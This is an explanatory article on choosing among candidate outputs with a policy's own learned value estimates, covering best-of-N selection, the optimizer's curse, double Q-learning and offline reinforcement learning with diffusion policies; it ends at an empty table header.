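# Using a policy's own learned value estimates to choose among candidate outputs

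## Policies, critics and choosing among candidates

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts and then receives a number, called the reward, that reflects how well things went. Many such programs also learn to predict how well things will turn out from any given point. Engineers mostly use these predictions during training, to tell good actions from bad ones. After training, a robot controller, game player or language model can also use its own predictions to choose among several possible outputs for the same situation, by scoring each one and keeping the highest. Whether this works better than taking the first output depends on how accurate the predictions are and in which direction they err.

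### Situations, values and advantages

At each step the program faces a situation s (usually called a state) and takes an action a. The policy, written π, is the rule that chooses the actions. It usually gives each action a probability and samples one. The return is the total reward from some point onward. Trainers often make later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

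OpenAI's *Part 1*, a primer on the field, defines value as the average return a program would get, over all chance outcomes, if it followed one particular policy from then on.

- V(s) is the expected return from situation s when π chooses every action.
- Q(s,a) is the expected return when the program first takes action a, whether or not π would have picked it, and follows π afterwards.
- The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better a is than what π does on average.

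Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates values with a column of five cells. The program can only move up or down, and the episode ends when it enters either end cell. Entering the bottom cell earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. Suppose the policy chooses up or down with equal probability at every step, and ignore discounting. V is then the probability of ending in the bottom cell, which is 1/4 from the highest of the three inner cells, 1/2 from the middle one and 3/4 from the lowest. From the middle cell, moving down leads to the cell with value 3/4, so that move has a Q of 0.75 and an advantage of +0.25. Moving up has a Q of 0.25 and an advantage of −0.25.

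Taking the action with the higher Q in every cell means always moving down, which reaches the reward every time. The coin-tosser is a terrible policy, but its values were good enough to produce a perfect one. This is an instance of what Murphy calls the policy improvement theorem: acting greedily on a policy's exact values never produces a worse policy. Taking the best-valued action once and then going back to π cannot lower the expected return, and neither can doing the same at each later step. Much of the case for choosing by value estimates rests on this theorem, but it requires exact values, and learned estimates are never quite exact.

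In text, the situation is the prompt plus the words so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that must continue a gloomy opening, "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ...", in a positive tone. The policy's most likely next word was "bad", and the sentence that followed was negative. A search guided by value estimates chose "person", and the sentence came out positive. As an invented numerical example, if the chance of a positive ending is 0.5 before the next word, 0.2 after "bad" and 0.7 after "person", the two words have advantages of −0.3 and +0.2.

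That subtraction needs only V. Adding a token to a text has exactly one possible result, and in the simplest setup all the reward comes at the end, so Q(s,a) equals V of the text with a added (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026, *Trust the Critic More*). Some training schemes also apply a small penalty at each token for drifting away from the original model, which adds a term to the equation. A robot can rarely predict exactly where a movement will leave it, so it needs Q or a model of the world to compare movements.

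### How a critic learns

The network that produces value estimates is the critic, and the literature often calls the policy the actor. One way to train a critic is regression on observed returns, also known as Monte Carlo estimation. The policy runs to the end of the episode, the trainer notes the return G that followed each situation along the way, and the estimate moves a little towards it:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [G − V(s)]

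Here η is a small step size. For a neural network, this means minimising the squared gap between prediction and return. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the critic's loss in this form for PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard training algorithm), with one term for every token position in every sampled response.

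Bootstrapping, or temporal-difference learning, does not wait for the end. It fills in the unseen part of the return with the critic's own estimate for the next situation, s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) stresses that this target is ready after a single step, whereas the observed return requires the whole episode. In the column of cells, if every estimate starts at zero and the program walks straight down from the highest inner cell, regression moves all three estimates towards 1. Bootstrapping moves only the lowest one, because the estimates ahead of the other two cells were still zero when the program passed through. The middle estimate starts to move on the second walk and the top one on the third.

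Observed returns are noisy because each one sums many chance events. Bootstrapped targets are less noisy, but any error in V(s′) passes into V(s), and Murphy warns that with neural networks the process can diverge. Practitioners therefore often blend the two. With language models, they have tended to stay close to observed returns. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) train their critic at every point of a text on the final reward (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so that V approximates the probability of eventual success. Wen and colleagues are an exception. Once the critic has proved accurate on a problem, they mostly stop generating after 10,000 further tokens and train the critic towards the average of its own estimates at the stopping points.

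Whichever target trainers use, the value estimate applies to one particular policy. The middle cell has a value of 0.5 under the coin-tossing policy and 1 under a policy that always moves down. Besta and colleagues explain that PPO updates the critic after each batch because the policy has changed, and so have its returns. Some methods, such as Q-learning, instead aim to estimate the values of the best possible policy by using the best next action in the target, but that is still a single policy.

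A critic fitted to π estimates a candidate's value if plain π, with no choosing, takes every later step. The estimate can therefore be wrong for a program that keeps choosing. In the middle cell, for example, the coin-tosser's Q for moving down was 0.75, but a program that chooses at every step gets 1.

### Best-of-N

The simplest way to choose is best-of-N:

1. Sample N candidates from π for the same situation.
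2. Score each candidate: Q(s,a) for an action, V for a text.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest score and discard the others.

Choosing among candidates leaves the policy's weights unchanged. *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (2025) defines the method formally for text, with independent candidates that are all complete before scoring begins. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 4 to 64 as the typical number of candidates for language models. The robot policy in the *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) samples several short movement sequences and executes the one with the highest Q-value. Its engineers also increase the sampling randomness so that the candidates are not nearly identical.

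Suppose a robot arm proposes four ways to grasp a cup. The true value of each grasp is the fraction of attempts that would succeed if the arm tried it many times. The robot never observes this fraction.

| Grasp | Critic's score | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.50 | +0.05 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.50 | −0.15 |

Best-of-4 picks B. The critic predicts that B will succeed 80% of the time, but its true success rate is 65%. A random grasp would succeed 60% of the time on average, so the choice gains five percentage points. A perfect critic would have picked C and gained fifteen. The critic's four errors add up to zero, so it is right on average, but taking the highest score favours candidates it overestimates.

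### Whose estimate is it?

A value estimate is the policy's own if the policy's network produces it or if it was fitted to the policy's returns. Often both are true. The classic method adds a value head, a small output layer on top of the policy's network. Some recent language models do without the extra layer. Wen and colleagues prompt the model to rate how promising a partial solution is, and train it to answer with a number between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) describes a research agent whose value estimate comes from the model's probabilities over a restricted set of next tokens. In that system, learning the values also changes the representations behind the agent's decisions.

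That side effect is not always welcome. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) uses separate networks for the policy and the critic, on the grounds that predicting return requires fine detail about the particular case, and a policy that shares this detail overfits and does worse on new tasks. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support for this separation in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They found that separate networks specialise, with the actor's tending to hold information relevant to action and the critic's tending to hold information about value and how the environment changes. Another concern with sharing is that the same error could both produce a bad candidate and give it a good score.

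A critic can also be trained later, for a policy that has stopped changing. Liu and colleagues cite a machine translation system and the Go program AlphaGo as examples. The RLDX-1 critic fits this description only loosely. It learned from previously recorded data, while the candidates come from a policy that had further training, so its makers had to worry about the mismatch.

*REAR* (2026), the loosest fit in this family of methods, uses no critic. It ranks responses by a weighted sum of the model's own log-probabilities, computed once in the ordinary context and once with extra text added. This requires no additional training, but the score was not fitted to observed returns, so calling it a value estimate is a bit of a stretch.

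| Kind of score | Weights shared with the policy | Training data | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value head, or another output of the same network | Most or all | The policy's returns during training | Return under the current policy |
| Separate critic trained with the policy | None | The same returns | The same |
| Critic fitted afterwards to a frozen policy | Usually none | Returns of the finished policy, or recorded data | Return under the policy behind the data |
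| Score read from the model's own probabilities | All | Nothing beyond the model's ordinary training | How probable the text is, which need not track return |
| For comparison: an external reward model | Usually none | Typically human preferences | Quality of a finished output, whoever wrote it |

The most common external scorer is a reward model, which gives a complete response a single score and stays frozen while the policy trains. A variant called the process reward model scores intermediate steps. As Li and colleagues explain, a process reward model assesses the steps written so far and needs people or programs to label steps, while a critic predicts how an unfinished text will turn out and learns from outcomes alone.

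The critic and the external scorer are less independent than the table suggests. PPO trains the critic on targets built from the scorer's rewards, so the critic learns to predict those rewards, reproducing the scorer's errors and adding its own. At the last token there is nothing left to forecast, so the critic's value is only an approximation of the reward model's score. The critic is distinctly useful earlier in the text, or when the scorer is unavailable, for instance because it needs a reference answer.

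### Why use it, and whether to trust it

Using the critic is appealing partly because PPO already trains one. Liu and colleagues complain that most teams then discard it. The critic can also score unfinished outputs, which an ordinary reward model is not built to do, and it is trained to evaluate this policy's outputs rather than text in general.

The argument for reusing a critic left over from training has weakened for language models, though. Many developers have switched to GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which needs no critic because it samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group average. *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts the saving at close to half of a training run's memory. Several research groups brought critics back during 2026, but training a model with GRPO leaves no critic to reuse.

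Li and colleagues tested how reliably their critic scored correct solutions to mathematics problems above incorrect ones, where chance would give 0.5. With solutions to all problems pooled, the critic reached 0.958 after only 256 tokens, largely by recognising which problems were hard. Best-of-N compares attempts at the *same* problem, and on those comparisons the critic started near chance and reached 0.84 only once it could see 4,096 tokens. Among attempts at the same problem with the same outcome, it also gave longer ones lower scores. When the researchers used the raw score as the reward in further training, the policy stopped reasoning altogether.

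Wen and colleagues favor using a critic, but they let its estimates replace real outcomes only on problems where it has been accurate before. In one test, they used the critic on every problem. The policy's score on olympiad proofs fell from 13.6% to 13.1% over ten training steps, while a comparable run that kept the accuracy condition reached 15.3%. At that point, only 18% of the sampled problems met the condition.

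Choosing by value worked in the column of cells because the values were exact. With a learned critic, success depends on whether its errors are small compared with the real differences in value between candidates for the same situation. Those differences may also be small, since the same policy produced all the candidates.

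## Why the top-scored candidate is overrated on average

The critic that scored four ways to grasp a cup was right on average but overrated the one it picked. A choice between just two grasps, which really succeed 50% and 40% of the time, shows that this was no accident. Suppose the critic's estimate for each grasp misses by exactly 0.10, upwards or downwards with equal probability, and the two errors are independent. That gives four equally likely cases:

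| Estimate for the 50% grasp | Estimate for the 40% grasp | Winning estimate | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Average: 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.525 | 0.475 |

The estimates for each grasp are correct on average, but the highest estimate is 0.05 too high on average. A grasp is more likely to be chosen when its estimate is too high, so overestimates are more common among the chosen grasps than among all grasps. Choosing the top-scored grasp is still better than picking at random, which would succeed only 45% of the time.

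### The optimizer's curse

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, traced failures of Q-learning to this effect. Q-learning takes a maximum over noisy estimates every time it computes a training target. Suppose n actions are equally good, and each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between −ε and +ε. The highest estimate is then too high by an average of

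ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

This bias is a third of ε for two actions, two-thirds of ε for five and about nine-tenths for twenty. It is largest when all the actions are equally good, and it disappears when the best action leads by so much that no error could change the order. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected little bias in games, where few moves are good, and a lot in navigation, where many movements are about equally good. Best-of-N usually resembles navigation, since all the candidates come from one policy.

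*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a decision analysis paper, gave this effect its name. The paper showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Its simplest illustration has three options that are each worth 0, with a Gaussian error of standard deviation 1 on each estimate. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

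The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, though more slowly than the paper originally reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raises the figure from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, a case in which the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. The original figures appear to be the gap between the winning estimate and the value of the *best* option, whereas disappointment is the gap between that estimate and the value of the option *chosen*. For the two grasps, the first gap is 0.025 and the second is 0.05.

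Andrew Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the problem is an over-optimistic estimate of the result, rather than a bad decision. He compares it to the winner's curse in auctions and bidding. For example, the builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the costs.

### How much of the gain is real

If the critic's errors are Gaussian, we can calculate exactly how much of the top candidate's score to believe. In a given situation, each candidate's score is S = T + E, where T is the candidate's true value relative to the policy's average and E is the critic's error. We assume that T and E are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variances A and B. We write m for the expected maximum of N standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1).

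1. The scores have variance A + B, so the highest of N scores averages m√(A+B).
2. Among candidates with a given score S, the true value averages S × A/(A+B), and the error averages S × B/(A+B). Each part gets a share of the score in proportion to its variance.
3. Best-of-N looks only at scores, so the winner's score splits in the same proportions.

Multiplying the winner's average score by each share gives

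true gain = mA/√(A+B)

overrating = mB/√(A+B)

If A = B = 1 and N = 16, m is about 1.77. The top-scored candidate's estimated gain over the policy's average is then about 2.50, but its true gain is about 1.25. The true gain is 0.73 with 4 candidates, 1.66 with 64 and 2.29 with 1,000. It keeps growing with N, but slowly, because m never exceeds √(2 ln N).

This conclusion also holds for a much noisier critic. With B = 9, the top-scored of 16 candidates has an average score of about 5.6 and an average true value of about 0.56. The score is a poor forecast, but the candidate is still better on average than a random one. Under these assumptions, selection helps at every N above 1, so overrating alone does not make it harmful. Overrating does matter when someone uses the winning score for another purpose, such as deciding whether any candidate is good enough to act on, or setting a target for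 further training, where the bias can accumulate.

The true gain also equals mρ√A, where ρ is the correlation between score and true value. *Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026) derives nearly the same law for language models that imitate a particular user's writing. There, the gain is roughly proportional to the product of the correlation, the spread in true quality and √(ln N). As N grows, quality therefore stays flat if the correlation is zero and falls if it is negative.

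Zhang and He measured quality by word overlap with what the user had written. When the task was to write titles for scholarly papers, the scores of a reward model shared by all users correlated negatively with quality on 46% of prompts, and choosing by those scores worked no better than choosing at random. Some of the negative correlations could be chance, since the researchers generated only 30 candidates per prompt, but the failure to beat random choice suggests that the problem was real.

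### Asking a second critic what the winner is worth

van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, removed the upward bias by separating two jobs that a single critic usually does at once. One set of estimates chooses the action. Another set, trained on separate experience, supplies the chosen action's value. He called this the double estimator.

Return to the two grasps and add a second critic, which also misses by 0.10 in either direction but independently of the first. The first critic picks the 50% grasp in three cases out of four and the 40% grasp in the fourth. The second critic had no part in the choice, so its estimates of the chosen grasps are right on average:

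¾ × 0.50 + ¼ × 0.40 = 0.475

This average of 0.475 equals the winner's average true value, so the winner is no longer overrated. But the target in Q-learning is the value of the best grasp, which is 0.50, so the estimate is now 0.025 too low. With one critic it was 0.525, too high by the same amount. van Hasselt proved that the double estimator never overestimates the best value on average, and that it underestimates it whenever there is some chance of choosing an inferior action.

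His roulette experiment shows how large the upward bias can get. The program could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, almost all of which lose about 5 cents on average, or stop playing for a payoff of zero. After 100,000 rounds of updating every action, ordinary Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22 with one common step-size setting and at more than $9 with another, because it fed its inflated maximum back into the targets each time. Double Q-learning, which keeps two tables of estimates and uses each to evaluate actions chosen with the other, approached the true values much faster.

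In best-of-N, the double estimator corrects the estimate of the winner's value but doesn't change which candidate wins. Averaging the two critics' scores improves the choice. In the Gaussian example with 16 candidates, averaging two independent critics halves the error variance and raises the true gain from 1.25 to 1.44. Van Hasselt's program also averaged its two tables when choosing actions. But because both critics then influence the choice, neither can give an unbiased estimate of the winner's value. Both methods also depend on the critics making different errors. If they learned the same error from similar data, the second critic will repeat it.

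### When more candidates do harm

The Gaussian calculation assumes that very large errors are extremely rare and that errors are independent of quality. If either assumption fails, considering more candidates can make the selected one worse.

Imagine a critic that scores 99% of candidates perfectly and gives the other 1% an enormous random bonus. If even one of those candidates is in the pool, it wins. When a policy produces such candidates with probability p, the chance that a pool of N contains at least one is

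1 − (1 − p)^N

The consequences depend on which candidates get the bonus. In the table below, true values have mean 0 and variance 1, except that the bad candidates in the last column are all worth −2.

| N | Chance that the pool contains an inflated score | Winner's true value if the bonus falls on random candidates | Winner's true value if it falls only on bad ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.99 | 0.91 |
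| 16 | 15% | 1.50 | 1.21 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.23 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.22 | −1.63 |

The random bonus is a crude version of a heavy-tailed error, where huge values are uncommon but not negligible. With Gaussian errors, a very high score usually indicates a good candidate that also got lucky. If the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed, a very high score mostly indicates a huge error on an ordinary candidate. Adding more candidates then erases the gains from the first few, but it does not push the winner below the policy's average as long as the errors are independent of quality. The winner falls below that average only when the errors favour bad candidates, as in the last column.

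Singh (2026) states the same formula in *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* and tests the danger in a two-dimensional navigation problem where the exact value of every move is known. The critics learned only from moves inside a small disk. The 256 candidates also included moves outside it, although the best possible move was always inside. Singh measured regret, the true value of the best candidate minus that of the one chosen. Regret was 0.57 for a random choice and 0.08 for the choice made using a critic trained by bootstrapping.

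Three other critics did worse than random on average. They were trained, at least in part, to distinguish goals that a move eventually led to from unrelated goals, which is a different skill from ranking moves towards one goal. The worst had a regret of 0.98 and chose a move outside the disk 94% of the time. As the number of candidates grew, the scores these critics gave their chosen moves rose while the true value of those moves fell. Robot experiments have shown the same pattern. The bootstrapped critic succeeded with exactly the same candidates, so a large pool is not dangerous in itself.

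When every answer is simply right or wrong, the harm can come from a less dramatic mismatch. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a race between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. If scores are Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). The mean matters most when n is small, but σ takes over as n grows. So if correct answers score higher on average (μ_c > μ_w) but incorrect ones vary more (σ_w > σ_c), accuracy first improves and eventually falls towards zero. The two maxima meet at roughly

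n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

With a gap of 1 between the means and σ_c = 1, this is about 7 candidates if σ_w is 1.5, but about 260 if σ_w is 1.3. So a number of candidates that is safe for one prompt could be far too many for another.

Accuracy can also fall at first and recover later as the number of candidates grows. It falls from one candidate to two if a random correct answer usually scores lower than a random incorrect one, and it recovers with more candidates if the very highest scores still belong to correct answers.

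Yano and colleagues also checked real scores, using 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often varied more, and with that combination, extra candidates eventually do harm. Even when extra candidates help, they reduce failures more slowly than their number might suggest. With a perfect checker, best-of-N fails only if all n answers are wrong, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with n. With an imperfect Gaussian scorer, the chance of failure shrinks only roughly as a power of n, so halving it means multiplying the number of candidates rather than adding a fixed number.

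In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured a rise and fall of this kind when they used an external reward model to choose among answers from a small Llama model. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. They prevented most of the decline by choosing more pessimistically, giving lower scores to atypical answers.

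### How far one choice can move the policy

Best-of-N can only return an output that the policy has proposed, which limits the damage from the critic's errors. If the policy produces an output y with probability π(y), the chance that y appears among N candidates is at most N × π(y). So best-of-N makes no output more than N times as likely as it is under the policy alone, however bad the critic is.

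The exact probability is also simple. Let F(y) be the chance that a random candidate scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that when no two outputs have the same score, best-of-N returns y with probability

F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

The first term is the probability that no candidate ranks above y, and subtracting the second removes the cases where y never appeared. Since F(y) − F⁻(y) = π(y), and a^N − b^N ≤ N(a − b) whenever 0 ≤ b ≤ a ≤ 1, selection can raise y's probability by at most a factor of N.

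The limit also applies to whole categories of output. If the policy does something dangerous once in 100,000 attempts, choosing among 16 candidates can raise the rate to at most 16 in 100,000. The average of any harm that is never negative, such as money lost, can grow at most 16-fold. Training the policy to maximise the critic's score has no comparable limit, because it can make a rare output routine. But a factor of N gives little protection against failures that are already fairly common. With 256 candidates, a 1% failure rate can rise to 92%. The limit also applies only to a single choice, so a program that picks the best of 16 at each of ten successive steps could make a particular sequence up to 16^10 (about a trillion) times as likely.

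Researchers often summarise the overall change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Here it is the average, over the outputs that best-of-N returns, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. No output becomes more than N times as likely, so the divergence cannot exceed log N. Beirami and colleagues prove a tighter bound:

KL ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, the formula gives about 1.84 for 16 candidates. Many earlier papers treated it as exact, but Beirami and colleagues disprove that using a policy with only two equally likely outputs. The output the scorer prefers can at most double in probability, so the divergence stays below log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when every individual output is very unlikely and N is not too large, as is often the case with long texts.

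The bound does not show whether the change is an improvement. It depends on N but not on the critic's accuracy, so it is the same for a perfect critic and one that ranks every candidate backwards. With 256 candidates, it is about 4.55 in both versions of the bonus example, although the winner is worth 0.22 in one and −1.63 in the other. Turning a KL divergence into a limit on how much the average reward can improve requires a further assumption. Mroueh and Nitsure, in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, show that the usual limit, proportional to the square root of the divergence, holds if extreme rewards under the original policy are about as rare as in a Gaussian distribution.

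### Why accuracy on ordinary candidates is not enough

An obvious response is to test the scorer before using it, for example by measuring how often it picks the wrong one of two randomly sampled answers. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that if this error rate is small, best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves as high a win rate as any method that can only sample answers and score them. The win rate is the probability that the chosen answer is truly better than a random one.

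This result is more favourable to best-of-N than earlier theory by Huang and colleagues, who concluded that the method was suboptimal. The two results do not contradict each other, because Huang and colleagues assumed that the scores were numerically close to the true rewards and measured the average true reward, whereas a win rate ignores how much worse a losing answer is. The win rate may well be the better measure for a chatbot that people judge by comparing answers, but it seems a poor choice for a robot that might drop and break something expensive.

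In both analyses, a large N remains dangerous. In the bonus example, when only bad candidates get the bonus, the critic still ranks about 98% of random pairs correctly, because only about 2% of pairs include an inflated candidate. The critic works well for choosing among 16 candidates, but among 256 it picks a bad one 92% of the time. Random pairs test the critic mostly on ordinary candidates, while best-of-N depends on the few with the highest scores.

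*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) tested how much such accuracy figures can promise in practice. It used 14 scorers, one of which simply measured length, to choose among 32 answers to each question on five benchmarks. In nearly all of the 70 combinations, the statistics on how well a scorer agreed with the truth could not rule out the worst possible result, a wrong choice on every question. In 30 of them, the scorer did worse than a rule that always returned the answer in the same position, such as the seventh. (The comparison is a little unfair, since the researchers picked the best position in hindsight.)

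Still, within a benchmark, the scorers with higher pairwise accuracy nearly always chose better answers, with a median rank correlation of 0.86.

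## Choosing actions with a critic learned from recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of recordings, with no further practice. The recordings list the situations a robot faced, the actions it took and the rewards it received. Engineers use it when practice would be expensive or dangerous.

A critic trained only on recordings makes errors like any other critic, but no new experience corrects them. As Goo and Niekum (2021) explain in *You Only Evaluate Once*, a robot that is still practising will try an action that its critic overrates, collect less reward than predicted, and lower the estimate. With recordings alone, the estimate stays too high. If the recordings contain thousands of gentle grasps of a cup and no violent ones, the critic will still output a value for a violent grasp, and that value depends on how the network happens to generalise.

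Bootstrapping spreads such errors. Q-learning's targets use the maximum estimated value over actions, which can include actions that never appear in the recordings, and an inflated estimate for one of these also inflates the targets for earlier situations.

Goo and Niekum also show that, without some extra constraint, a critic trained on recorded data can learn to ignore the action and output roughly the state's value, V(s), for every candidate. The ranking is then close to arbitrary, and a bad candidate can easily be chosen.

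### Propose, score, act, repeat

The standard design limits the choice to actions that resemble the recorded ones. Engineers train one network only to imitate the recordings (behaviour cloning) and train a critic on the same data. The robot then applies best-of-N at every step, sampling N actions from the imitation policy and executing the one with the highest Q(s,a). It observes the new situation before choosing again.

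Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling*, point out that the imitation policy must not produce actions unlike those in the data, because the critic's scores are unreliable there. They add that it must also cover the actions that are in the data, because only actions the policy proposes can be chosen.

A simple policy can fail on both counts. Chen and colleagues placed a simulated car midway between two goals, with a throttle running from −1 (full speed left) to 1 (full speed right). Either extreme is optimal, and the recordings contained both. A Gaussian policy has only one peak, so when it imitates both extremes it ends up near zero, and the car hardly moves. Their method, Selecting from Behavior Candidates (SfBC), imitates with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action over several steps and can represent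 many peaks. SfBC scored 100 on this task, while a leading method with a Gaussian policy scored 15.7. When the researchers deleted the recordings of leftward trips, the Gaussian policy also scored 100.

SfBC samples 32 candidate actions and normally executes the one with the highest score. In walking and running tasks, Chen and colleagues instead averaged the four highest-scoring actions, which made performance steadier. Averaging reduces the effect of a single overrated candidate, but it would be a bad idea for the car, because averaging full left and full right would leave it standing still.

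*FLOWRL* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning with diffusion policies, reports that researchers increasingly use best-of-N when evaluating these policies.

### Training a critic without scoring unseen actions

Restricting the candidates protects the robot's choices, but the critic still needs sound training targets. Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023), in *IDQL*, pair a diffusion policy with a critic from an earlier method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never takes a maximum over actions. IQL trains two networks:

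- V(s) minimises the average of |τ − 1(u<0)| × u², where u = Q(s,a) − V(s).
- Q(s,a) minimises the average of (r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a))².

The term 1(u<0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. Both averages include only recorded situations and actions. When τ is 0.5, V(s) becomes the ordinary average of Q over the recorded actions. When τ is 0.9, the loss for setting V too low is nine times the loss for setting it too high by the same amount, so V moves up towards the better recorded actions. Statisticians call the resulting value an expectile.

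For example, suppose half the recorded actions in a situation have a Q of 1 and the other half have a Q of 0. V settles at 0.5 if τ is 0.5, and at 0.9 if τ is 0.9. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest Q among the recorded actions, and the training targets still use only recorded actions. Setting τ above 0.5 also suits a robot that chooses at every step, because V then estimates a situation's value assuming that later actions will be better than the average recorded one.

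The drawback is that rare successes raise V only slightly. If one recorded action in a hundred has a Q of 1 and the rest have 0, then V is about 0.08 when τ is 0.9, whereas the maximum Q is 1.

IQL never scores unseen actions during training, so its critic never learns to give them low scores. If the imitation policy produces such an action when the robot is in use, the critic may well overrate it. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues found that a plain network for the diffusion policy produced many of these outliers, and that raising N then lowered performance, especially in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. A better-designed network produced fewer outliers. With that network, a larger N helped in walking and running tasks and made little difference in the mazes.

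On D4RL, a standard collection of recordings, IDQL averaged 79 points over six mazes, compared with 74 for SfBC and 63 for the original IQL with its Gaussian policy. On nine walking and running tasks, IDQL averaged 82, SfBC 76 and IQL 77. IDQL improved on IQL more in the mazes, where the recordings show undirected wandering and the robot must join pieces of different journeys.

### Where the recordings are thin

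Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried a variant that they call evaluation sampling. They started with finished policies that had already learned from a critic, sampled 50 actions at each step, and executed the one with the highest Q. Their results for policies trained with IQL show how much the outcome depends on the data. (Scores are comparable within a row, but not always between rows.)

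| Task and recordings | Policy alone | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 65.2 | 77.2 |
| Quadruped, mixed recordings | 94.0 | 97.1 |
| Humanoid, mixed recordings | 92.1 | 80.9 |
| Walking and running | 88.1 | 72.3 |
| Walking and running, 90% of recordings from random actions | 83.1 | 50.6 |

Cetin and colleagues attribute the pattern to coverage. The quadruped recordings included deliberate exploration, so the critic was trained on a wide range of actions, while the humanoid recordings came only from policies performing particular tasks. They also describe coverage as good in the mazes and narrow in the walking and running data.

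The last row doesn't fit this explanation well. Choosing did the most damage there, even though random actions should provide plenty of variety. Many of the simulated robots may fall over soon after they start acting randomly. The recordings would then cover many actions near the starting position and very few in mid-stride. If so, variety matters only in the situations the policy reaches.

Choosing by value also works on physical robots. In *Steering Your Generalists*, Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024) introduced value-guided policy steering (V-GPS). They trained one critic on about 175,000 demonstrations and used it to choose actions for several ready-made robot policies, without needing access to the policies' weights. The demonstrations had no rewards, so the researchers assigned a reward of 0 to the last three steps of each one and −1 to every earlier step.

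On six real tasks, with 50 candidates per step, V-GPS raised the success rate of the Octo-small-1.5 policy from 24% to 44%, or from 29 to 53 successes in 120 attempts. Octo often dropped a mushroom before reaching the cloth. The critic gave higher scores to keeping the gripper closed until the mushroom was over the cloth, and success on that task rose from 35% to 70%. In simulation, all five policies tested improved on average, though two gained only one or two percentage points. These simulation figures use the best of several settings for each policy.

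Tests on a simulated task, putting an eggplant in a basket, show the separate contributions of the policy and the critic. The Octo-small policy succeeded 49% of the time, both alone and when one of its candidates was picked at random. When the critic chose among the candidates, the policy succeeded 84% of the time. When the critic chose among completely random actions instead, the robot never succeeded.

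Nakamoto and colleagues also compared two critics on this task. With an IQL critic, the success rate was 59% with 10 candidates and 35% with 100, well below the policy alone. Their main critic, Cal-QL, learns to give lower scores to actions outside the recordings. With it, the success rate was 84% with 50 candidates and 63% with 100. On a second task, picking up a can, the IQL critic showed no such decline.

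### A policy that never learns from the critic

SfBC, IDQL and V-GPS train the policy that proposes actions without using the critic. Most other offline methods train the policy to prefer actions that the critic rates highly. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using 30 simulated tasks from the OGBench benchmark, five in each of six environments.

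They trained an imitation policy for a million steps with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, then froze it and trained a critic for another million steps. At each step of a task, the policy proposed N actions and the critic chose one. For comparison, they trained other policies jointly with their critics. With the IQL critic, the average success rate was 47.89% for the jointly trained policy and 68.49% for the frozen policy when the critic chose its actions.

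| Environment | Imitation alone | Jointly trained with IQL | Frozen imitation policy, IQL critic chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
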